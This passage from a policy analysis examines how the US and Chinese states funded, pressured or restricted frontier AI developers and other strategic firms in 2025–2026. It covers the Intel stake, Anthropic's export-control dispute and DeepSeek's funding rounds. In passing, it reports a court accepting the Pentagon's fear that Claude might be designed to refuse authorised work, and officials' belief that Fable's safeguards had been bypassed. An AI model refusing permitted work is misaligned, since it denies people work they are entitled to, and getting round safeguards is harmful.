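Investors were still willing to cover OpenAI's losses at the time. The funding round it completed in March 2026 raised $122 billion, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, and one of the round's leaders was the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which also owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI. Even a borrower with plenty of money would like a guarantee, because it makes borrowing cheaper, so the remark is weak evidence that private funding was running out. The speed of the withdrawal is more relevant to the forecast, because it suggests that asking the state for help is politically damaging for a developer,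 at least while others are offering to invest.

### Intel

The Biden administration awarded Intel, once the leading American chipmaker, up to $11 billion in federal grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, and the Trump administration then held back the rest, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises WIRED's reporting on court papers. In August Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese technology companies. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release the grants in exchange for about a tenth of the company.

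The board's papers, made public through a shareholder's lawsuit, show how hard the department pushed. The lawyer warned Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). Intel's finance chief heard that rejecting the deal would have consequences, and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The directors accepted within days. Intel's lawyers dispute the lawsuit's account and say the company negotiated a deal that benefited both sides, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

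The US government received 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. Trump wrote that the United States had "paid nothing" for the shares, which was true in the sense that the government had already awarded Intel the money.

It is less clear whether Intel needed the money. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) describes the company as desperate for cash, and Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024. SAN points out that Intel was not in danger of collapse. Private investors were also willing to buy. On the day Shapiro made his offer, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion at $23 a share, while the government paid about $20.50. A month later Nvidia agreed to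 invest $5 billion, though the government's involvement may have encouraged it. The administration had also caused part of Intel's cash shortage by holding back the grants.

The stake gives the government little power. Intel described it in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. As a grant-maker, it could withhold each payment until Intel met targets for building its factories. The new agreement released the remaining grants and dropped conditions attached to the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the administration for failing to secure the worker protections that the CHIPS Act guaranteed. The government's written rights over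 Intel may therefore have shrunk when it became the largest shareholder.

In August 2025, the administration had considerable power over Intel because of the unpaid grants and the president's threats, and it used that power to get the shares. This is the reverse of the forecast of a state-backed race, in which a state buys shares and gains power from them.

The deal did well as an investment, with the stake worth $36 billion in April 2026, according to *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (The Business Times). But other companies may now trust federal promises less, since Intel had to give up shares for money it had already won. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the administration relies on laws that earlier governments used for grants, loans and subsidies, and that using them to become a shareholder may be illegal. A judge is due to hear the Intel case on 10 December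 2026, according to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiff's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) names the Commerce Department, Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's directors as defendants.

### MP Materials

The Pentagon took on several roles in its July 2025 deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and aircraft. It bought $400 million of preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares, and received a ten-year warrant to buy more. The commonly quoted 15% stake assumes that it converts all the preferred stock and exercises the whole warrant (Yeni Şafak, *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*).

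The Pentagon's promises as a customer matter at least as much to MP Materials. It guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, when the market price was around $60. On the roughly 1,300 tonnes the company made in 2024, a $50 gap would cost the government $65 million a year, and the cost would rise with production. The Pentagon also promised to ensure that all the output of a new magnet factory finds a buyer.

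MP Materials needed help more than Intel did. Its main problem was low prices rather than a shortage of capital. Chinese producers could sell so cheaply that investors in a Western mine might never earn their money back. Once the Pentagon guaranteed a price, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion to finance the new factory.

Frontier developers are in a different position. Anthropic, for example, had more demand in 2026 than it could serve. A price guarantee would help such developers only if cheap Chinese models took their customers. The US government might then support American developers to keep an AI industry at home, even if they could have raised the money to train their next models without its help.

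### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025. The U.S. president could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and he asked for a golden share as a condition of approval. The share lets the government veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, and the transfer of production or jobs abroad, among other decisions. The government paid nothing for it, and U.S. Steel did not need government money because Nippon had promised to invest about $11 billion.

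In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after Lutnick reportedly warned the company that the government would use its veto powers. The government's 9.9% stake in Intel gives it no comparable right to keep a factory open.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the state veto a sale to foreign owners, the release of a model or the start of a training run above a certain size. The state could use the veto to slow the developer down, but not to make reluctant owners train faster or build weapons, because a veto can only stop what a company proposes. A country that held golden shares in all its developers would have more power to slow the race than it has now, but the companies would still pay for the race and choose its direction.

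### Compulsion and full ownership

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Trump used the act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid-19 patients. The health department then agreed to pay about $489 million for 30,000 of them. General Motors did not need the contract to survive and had already been preparing to make ventilators with another company.

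Legal powers can cost the state even less than that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The government did not need to be Anthropic's customer or owner to do this. It has also made money from its control over exports. Nvidia's arrangements with the administration include fees of 15% on certain chip sales to China and 25% on sales of more advanced chips, though Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal rules.

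Full ownership gives the state the most control, but taxpayers don't necessarily bear the cost. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity in a poor region. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them, but the authority now covers its costs from electricity sales and its own bonds. A state could in principle run an AI developer the same way, with customers paying for the training and officials deciding what to train. But the government would first have to acquire the company, which would be extremely expensive unless the company had already failed.

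### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

OpenAI, the White House and Senator Bernie Sanders all discussed public stakes in AI companies in 2026. OpenAI had first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, according to the news site Semafor. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, links the remark to growing unease about AI among Trump's supporters and to an argument Sanders had made days earlier.

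Trump's cabinet discussed two ways to hold shares in AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lutnick preferred to put them in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. The government would have little influence over the companies if the shares were spread across millions of children's accounts, whereas the managers of a single fund could vote all the shares together.

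Altman's offer of a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation, was public by early July. He wanted every other large American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays each resident a yearly dividend. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who profits from them. Wang also notes that the original report had not been independently verified.

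The OpenAI stake would be worth roughly $125 per person if divided among about 340 million Americans. People could not spend even that much, because AI developers put their money into growth and don't pay dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends for a very long time. Alaska's fund, by contrast, started with cash from oil revenue.

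OpenAI needed money in 2026, but a developer short of cash would sell the 5%. At the March valuation, the sale would have covered more than nine months of losses at OpenAI's recent rate. By giving the shares away, OpenAI stood to gain goodwill and perhaps protection against harsher proposals, and it would not fall behind its rivals because they would all have to give up the same share.

Sanders's bill would give the public half of the voting shares in the largest AI companies, through a fund worth $7 trillion on paper, or more than $20,000 per American. Half the votes would let the government block any decision that needs a shareholder majority. This comes closest to the control assumed in the forecast of a state-backed race, but Sanders justifies it by arguing that the public deserves a share of the gains and a say in the technology. The bill had not received a committee hearing by July.

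Most other companies showed little interest in the idea or stayed out of the discussion. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected it in June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed a stake with the White House. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not done so either, although Anthropic's policy proposals had mentioned sovereign wealth funds and accounts that give citizens capital. By July no developer had publicly joined Altman's plan. An AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that had praised the idea would not seriously try to carry it out.

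The government could buy shares, but high valuations make that expensive. At its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of Anthropic would cost $150 billion, about fifteen times what the administration had committed to all its corporate stakes by February 2026. Such a stake would not necessarily bring any control, since investors who have put in billions have very little say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

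A state that owned shares in the developers would also have a financial reason to let them race. If it held 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation, an order that delayed a new model and cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion. Officials might give the order anyway, but they would have to explain the loss to citizens whose accounts had shrunk. Private backers already face this conflict, and public shareholding would extend it to the government that is supposed to restrain the developers.

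### After the November elections

The administration remained interested in taking company stakes after the Republicans lost control of Congress. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to ask Nvidia for shares. By 1 December he had discussed this with his officials but not with the company.

Bessent argued against a federal stake in Nvidia because the company doesn't need the money, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The government turned grants to Intel into shares, but it has awarded Nvidia no grants that it could convert, so it would have to buy shares or press the company to give them up. Trump worried that a purchase might expose the government to claims of insider trading. He also owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, though the White House says that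 outside institutions manage his investments.

The administration also wants to help AI companies without owning any of them. It plans to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them sell abroad, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026). Diplomatic support of this kind costs the government little and could bring the companies a lot of revenue, which would strengthen their position in the race and make them slightly less likely to need public money.

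The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would give some of the Pentagon's stakes a firmer legal basis. According to the Cato Institute, Section 1051 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital a dedicated account and express authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. That list doesn't include AI developers. Section 1053 would require the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees the unredacted terms of its past debt and equity investments within 30 days of the bill becoming law. The House and Senate still have to agree on a final text.

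The Cato Institute's frequently quoted count of 41 federal stakes includes some that the government does not yet own. In November 2026, Cato classed 22 as announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant to buy shares later. The list includes GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker in which the government agreed to take about 2%, and Lithium Americas, where the Energy Department postponed loan payments in exchange for warrants to buy 5%. None of the 2025 and 2026 deals in these accounts gave the government shares in a frontier AI developer.

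The new Congress may slow the administration's acquisition of company stakes. Democrats have already asked for documents on MP Materials, Lithium Americas and other deals, and Cato's Tad DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027. But they are divided on public ownership. Sanders, who caucuses with them, wants a much larger public holding than Trump has suggested, and a Democratic majority may object more to how Trump acquires shares than to public ownership.

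### The case against ownership

Cato and R Street, which both favour free markets, oppose public stakes of any size. Adam Thierer of R Street argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, when only competition can show which ones work. This is a strong objection to Sanders's plan or a national monopoly. It applies less to a passive, non-voting stake, unless officials treat the stake as a reason to favour the company.

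Owning shares in suppliers might well distort the government's decisions. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Senate committee that wrote the defence bill acknowledges a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" in its report. In AI the conflict of interest could be worse, since the government would assess the safety of models whose sales affected the value of its shares.

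Cato's Scott Lincicome calls the Intel deal coercion and warns that companies under such pressure start making decisions for political rather than business reasons. The lawsuit papers support his claim of coercion. They are weaker evidence about the effects of ownership, because the government applied the pressure before it had any shares and could have made similar threats to a company it never intended to invest in.

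Supporters answer that taxpayers often bear the losses when public investments fail, so they should share the profits when they succeed. Lutnick defended the Intel deal this way, and Solyndra and Tesla show why the argument appeals. It justifies asking for shares when a company wants new public money, but not changing the terms of grants that Intel had already won, and it hardly applies to a developer that has not asked for support.

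Instead of government shareholdings, Holtz-Eakin recommends long-term purchase contracts, and R Street prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Cato points out that most of the companies it tracks had already worked with federal agencies through contracts, grants or loans that did not require them to give up shares. A tax on AI profits could distribute the gains more directly than shares that pay no dividends, and a law on large training runs would give the government more control than a 5% stake. Congress would have to pass either one, but the administration arranged the Intel and MP Materials deals by itself.

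## Security and safety as reasons for state control

In 2026 the US government took its most forceful actions against a frontier developer, and it did so without buying shares or lending money. Officials acted because AI models had become useful for hacking, intelligence and war. The main alternative to the cost explanation is that states will want control over the best models for these reasons, however rich the developers are. If so, states may never pay for training.

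If cost is the main cause of state involvement, the state should intervene first at the developers with the weakest finances, whereas if security is the main cause, it should intervene first at those with the most capable models. The table lists the five American episodes of 2026 that bear on this.

| Episode | Legal power | What developers had to do | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, from February | procurement law | nothing directly, but military contractors had to cut ties with Anthropic | the government put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk |
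| Executive order, 2 June | the president's authority over federal agencies | nothing, since taking part is voluntary | none for training models |
| Restrictions on Mythos and Fable, 12 to 30 June | export control law | get a licence before any foreign national used the models | none |
| White House accord, 29 September | none | keep voluntary promises on controls and audits | none reported |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | the president's authority over his own officials | nothing | none reported |

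### Limits on military use

By early 2026 Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified government systems, but its terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use anything it bought for any lawful purpose. In February, after negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that earlier governments had reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

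A dissatisfied customer would normally buy from someone else, but the government used the designation to tell every military contractor, supplier and partner to end commercial ties with Anthropic. The government could therefore threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than its own contract was worth.

Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on four of its five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, citing an internal memo that raised the company's risk level because it had talked to the press. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation under a different rule. The majority wrote that what mattered under that rule was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the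 Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse authorised work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in military work, but that other federal agencies may still use it.

The dispute did little visible damage to Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, though a late-March injunction may have limited the harm. The government also remained interested in the company's models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites early June reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

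### A voluntary route before release

On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. It also directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws, a much smaller form of support than funding a training run.

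The choice of test favours the security explanation. The test measures what a model can do regardless of cost, so a cheap model could cross the threshold while a billion-dollar one stayed below it.

The administration was divided over the order and withdrew a first version in late May. According to Semafor, officials later told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop the similar reviews it had been doing while they put the order into effect. Within days of signing the order, Trump also signed a memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial and open-source AI faster (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious, custodial stance in the two documents, though that description fits the order better than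 the memorandum.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version of the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, and officials believed someone had found a way around them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

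Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models had the abilities in question, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders cannot settle this because the details remain classified or disputed. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, which invests in, supplies and competes with Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told a House committee that the decision followed the government's own risk assessment, not a phone call. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

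On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. GovConWire lists pre-release access and evaluation first among the company's commitments. The government thus obtained from one developer much of what its order had made voluntary.

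The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the developer has exported any technology, because users receive answers to their prompts but never the model's parameters or source code. The department could reply that a rival might train its own model on enough answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

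Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that under the department's published advice since 2009, remote use of software did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether remote use is an export.

Legal doubts about the June order did not help Anthropic, because it took effect immediately and the company complied the same day. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

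### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government returned to voluntary measures in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court could enforce it.

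Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force coordinates federal policy to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* adds that Clayton must plan responses to threats that AI makes possible. The Justice Department then created its own task force to coordinate investigations and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

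Neither body appears to have new powers over developers. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief is modest evidence that he sees AI as a security matter, though he also told the Force to consult consumers and religious organisations.

### Developers who want the state to act

Some of the pressure for state control comes from the industry. Anthropic objected to the June restrictions but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In July, employees of AI developers called for government action in a letter. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according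 to the news agency ANI.

These developers want the government to set rules rather than provide money. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, but a government can set the same limit for all of them. Even a very profitable developer can therefore have a reason to involve the state. Its motives may be mixed, since large companies can usually meet strict rules more easily than small ones.

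### The Cairo Review's four triggers

The Cairo Review essay identifies four developments that could push Washington towards much stronger control:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn about a major training run or release too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
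- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, for example in cyber operations or targeting.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its weapons or intelligence systems.

None of the four has to do with a developer's finances. The essay, like the case for soft nationalization, predicts that control would grow in stages, with a takeover only after lesser measures had failed or a crisis had struck. It describes a system like the defence industry's as more likely than state ownership. Companies would stay private but would have to report to the government, have staff cleared for secret work and give the state priority in an emergency.

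Two triggers had partly occurred by mid-2026. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and the NSA was reportedly using it. The essay also predicts that each dispute will strengthen the case for formal powers, but the evidence is mixed. The administration extracted lasting promises from Anthropic, but then chose an accord with no legal force. The essay acknowledges that the administration also has a reason to hold back, because foreign customers have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models if Washington can cut off American ones without warning.

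### Which explanation fits 2026

The events of 2026 fit the security explanation better than the cost explanation. In the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company made an operating profit and held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. If financial weakness had prompted state intervention, OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a quarter, would have been the obvious first candidate. The government did approach OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but it did so because of the model's capabilities.

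Politics could explain part of this pattern. The government had been fighting Anthropic since February, and Judge Lin found that it had retaliated against the company. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would also have targeted it in June, so that choice is weak evidence of a security motive. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. Still, the evidence is limited to a handful of decisions by one government within a few months.

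The cost explanation has also not really been tested, because it concerns what happens when investors stop paying, and in 2026 they were still paying. The episodes show that a state will intervene without a shortage of private money, but not what it would do if there were one. Money did influence the developers' own behaviour, since OpenAI, which had larger losses, was the one that floated a federal guarantee and offered the government shares.

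The security route could matter more to the forecast than any single premise about cost. In the illustrative calculation at the start, the cost chain had a probability of 0.12, and other causes produced a state-backed race in a fifth of the remaining cases, for a total of about 0.30. Raising one of the six premises from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the total only to 0.32. Doubling the share from other causes to two-fifths gives

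0.12 + 0.88 × 0.4 ≈ 0.47.

The events of 2026 justify only part of such an increase. Officials gained influence over who could use a model and when, but not over what developers trained or why, and the state did not fund any of the training.

### How cost and security could combine

Security controls can make a developer's finances worse. In the earlier example, a developer with a 50% margin needed about $1.7 billion a month in revenue to recover the cost of a $5 billion model within six months. If a government review delays the launch by one month and the successor still arrives on time, the developer has only five months and needs $2 billion a month, or 20% more. A developer with thin margins might then reasonably ask the state that imposed the delay to share the cost.

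A government could also use its security powers to gain ownership of AI developers. Semafor suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could be a step towards government shareholdings if Trump chose pressure over persuasion, as he had with Intel. High costs make this easier by keeping the number of frontier developers small. They also tie developers to a few cloud companies, which can see how customers use the models and alert officials to problems, as Amazon reportedly did.

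The two causes would reinforce each other most if investors pulled back while the armed forces relied on a developer's model. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, lists both fears of an AI valuation bubble and rising military demand among the trends that could make AI more of a security matter. Defence contracts on the recent scale could not replace private investment. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, or about $10.6 billion a year. Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The government would need a much larger programme, and would probably fund the developer whose models its armed forces and intelligence agencies most needed, even if another developer was closer to bankruptcy.

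## State money outside the United States

In 2026 the US government could restrict frontier developers without paying for them, because private investors were already funding them. Investors elsewhere have supplied far less. According to Stanford's AI Index, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the American figure rose to $285.9 billion in 2025. If high costs lead governments to fund AI where private money is scarce, the evidence should be easiest to find outside the United States.

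### China's funds, banks and telecom companies

Most of the Chinese state's AI spending goes to chips, data centers and small companies, not to the leading developers. Ministries, provinces and cities invest public money in companies through guidance funds, usually alongside other investors. Economists estimated that government venture funds put $184 billion into about 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is an average of $19 million each, enough to start a company but not to train a frontier model. In January 2025 the central government added a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

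The largest specialised fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry, local governments and state banks put $47 billion into its third phase in 2024, according to Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report relaying the Financial Times. This phase invests in chipmaking equipment and materials. Earlier money went to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and to the memory maker YMTC. The first phase dates from 2014, before training costs were a concern, so the fund's purpose is to reduce dependence on foreign chips rather than to meet those costs.

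In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. Much of that is credit, which borrowers have to repay. Chinese cities also subsidise computing directly. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan in 2025 for vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented compute.

China's state telecom companies build many of the data centers. China Mobile planned to spend about 37 billion yuan on computing in 2025, a quarter of its capital budget. The Cairo Review essay adds that the agency that supervises the central government's companies has pushed them to build more compute, and that the current five-year plan calls for the government to buy and lease computing services.

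Together these channels make the state a major buyer of infrastructure. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expected Chinese spending on AI infrastructure to reach nearly $100 billion in 2025, compared with more than $300 billion by American companies. Bank of America forecast a similar total for China, with up to $56 billion coming from the government and about $24 billion from the big internet companies.

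### Who pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 for a strong model trained at low cost, is the best test of whether rising costs push a Chinese developer towards the state. It long refused outside money and relied on funding from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In 2026 it began seeking outside investment to pay for computing capacity and improve staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. In May China's state-backed Big Fund was negotiating to lead the first round, and Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026) suggested that the company might be about to become a state project.

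The Big Fund, however, does not appear in the later lists of investors, and the national AI fund contributed less than 1 billion yuan. The first-round figures come mainly from 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and the second-round figures mainly from 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, which relays reporting by The Information.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
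| Total | about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 billion | none reported |
| Tencent, internet company | about 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL, battery maker, and its chairman | about 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State investors | 2% | 27%, or about 28.5 billion |

The state investors in the second round included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, which each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Across both rounds, about 19% of the money came from the state and the rest from private investors. This split is approximate because some of the other investors, such as SMIC, have state shareholders.

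State investors got very little formal control. All second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state's part is nearly 5%, and none of these investors can vote. The first round worked the same way except for the national AI fund, which invested outside the partnership that Liang manages. Its stake is probably about a quarter of one percent. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the first round as strengthening Liang's position.

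The episode partly supports the forecast of a state-backed race. The cost of compute drove DeepSeek to look for outside money, and the state's share of that money rose steeply within four months. But private investors had not refused to invest. City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* reports that strong demand carried the second round well past its initial target of 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek also doubled the target because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. State companies may simply have wanted part of a popular investment. One of them, CITIC Securities, is also preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing.

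Other Chinese developers have also found funding without a state rescue. Moonshot completed several funding rounds in 2026, reaching a valuation of $35 billion, and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba can pay for its models from its shopping and cloud businesses.

Chinese developers lack chips as well as money. DeepSeek's two rounds raised about $23 billion, enough to pay Anthropic's compute bill for roughly seven months at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Even with more money, DeepSeek could not easily buy equivalent compute, because China produces only a fraction as many AI chips as the United States and its chips are at least two generations behind, according to Meta.mk. Scarcity raises the price of the chips Chinese developers can get, so some of the state's investment offsets the effect of American export controls rather than bringing DeepSeek closer to the frontier.

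### Steering instead of seizure

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to take over its developers, because it can already influence them through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, access to compute and partnerships with state companies. A takeover might also drive away the engineers and commercial customers that the leading developers depend on and restrict their freedom to experiment, so a nationalized laboratory could fall behind even with plenty of state compute. According to the essay, gradual over-steering is the larger danger for China.

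It lists five situations in which Beijing might go further:

- an indispensable developer resists state guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's
- developers move their compute or ownership abroad in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable

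None of these triggers involves a developer that has run out of money, and neither do the essay's triggers for Washington. According to the essay, a takeover would again come only after smaller steps, such as tighter licences, mandatory access and direct instructions.

DeepSeek's second funding round, a few months after the essay, fits this account because the state invested billions without asking for votes. But voting rights are a poor measure of state influence in China, where the government could direct DeepSeek before it owned any shares. Washington, by comparison, has little say in Intel despite its stake. The private money in Chinese AI shows that investors bear most of the cost, but it is much weaker evidence of who would decide in a dispute over the pace or purpose of training.

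### Gulf funds in American companies

Unlike most governments, the Gulf states have a great deal of capital, but they have no leading AI developer of their own. Abu Dhabi created MGX in 2024 through Mubadala, one of its sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership that plans to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow enough to bring the total to $100 billion. In October 2025 the partners agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

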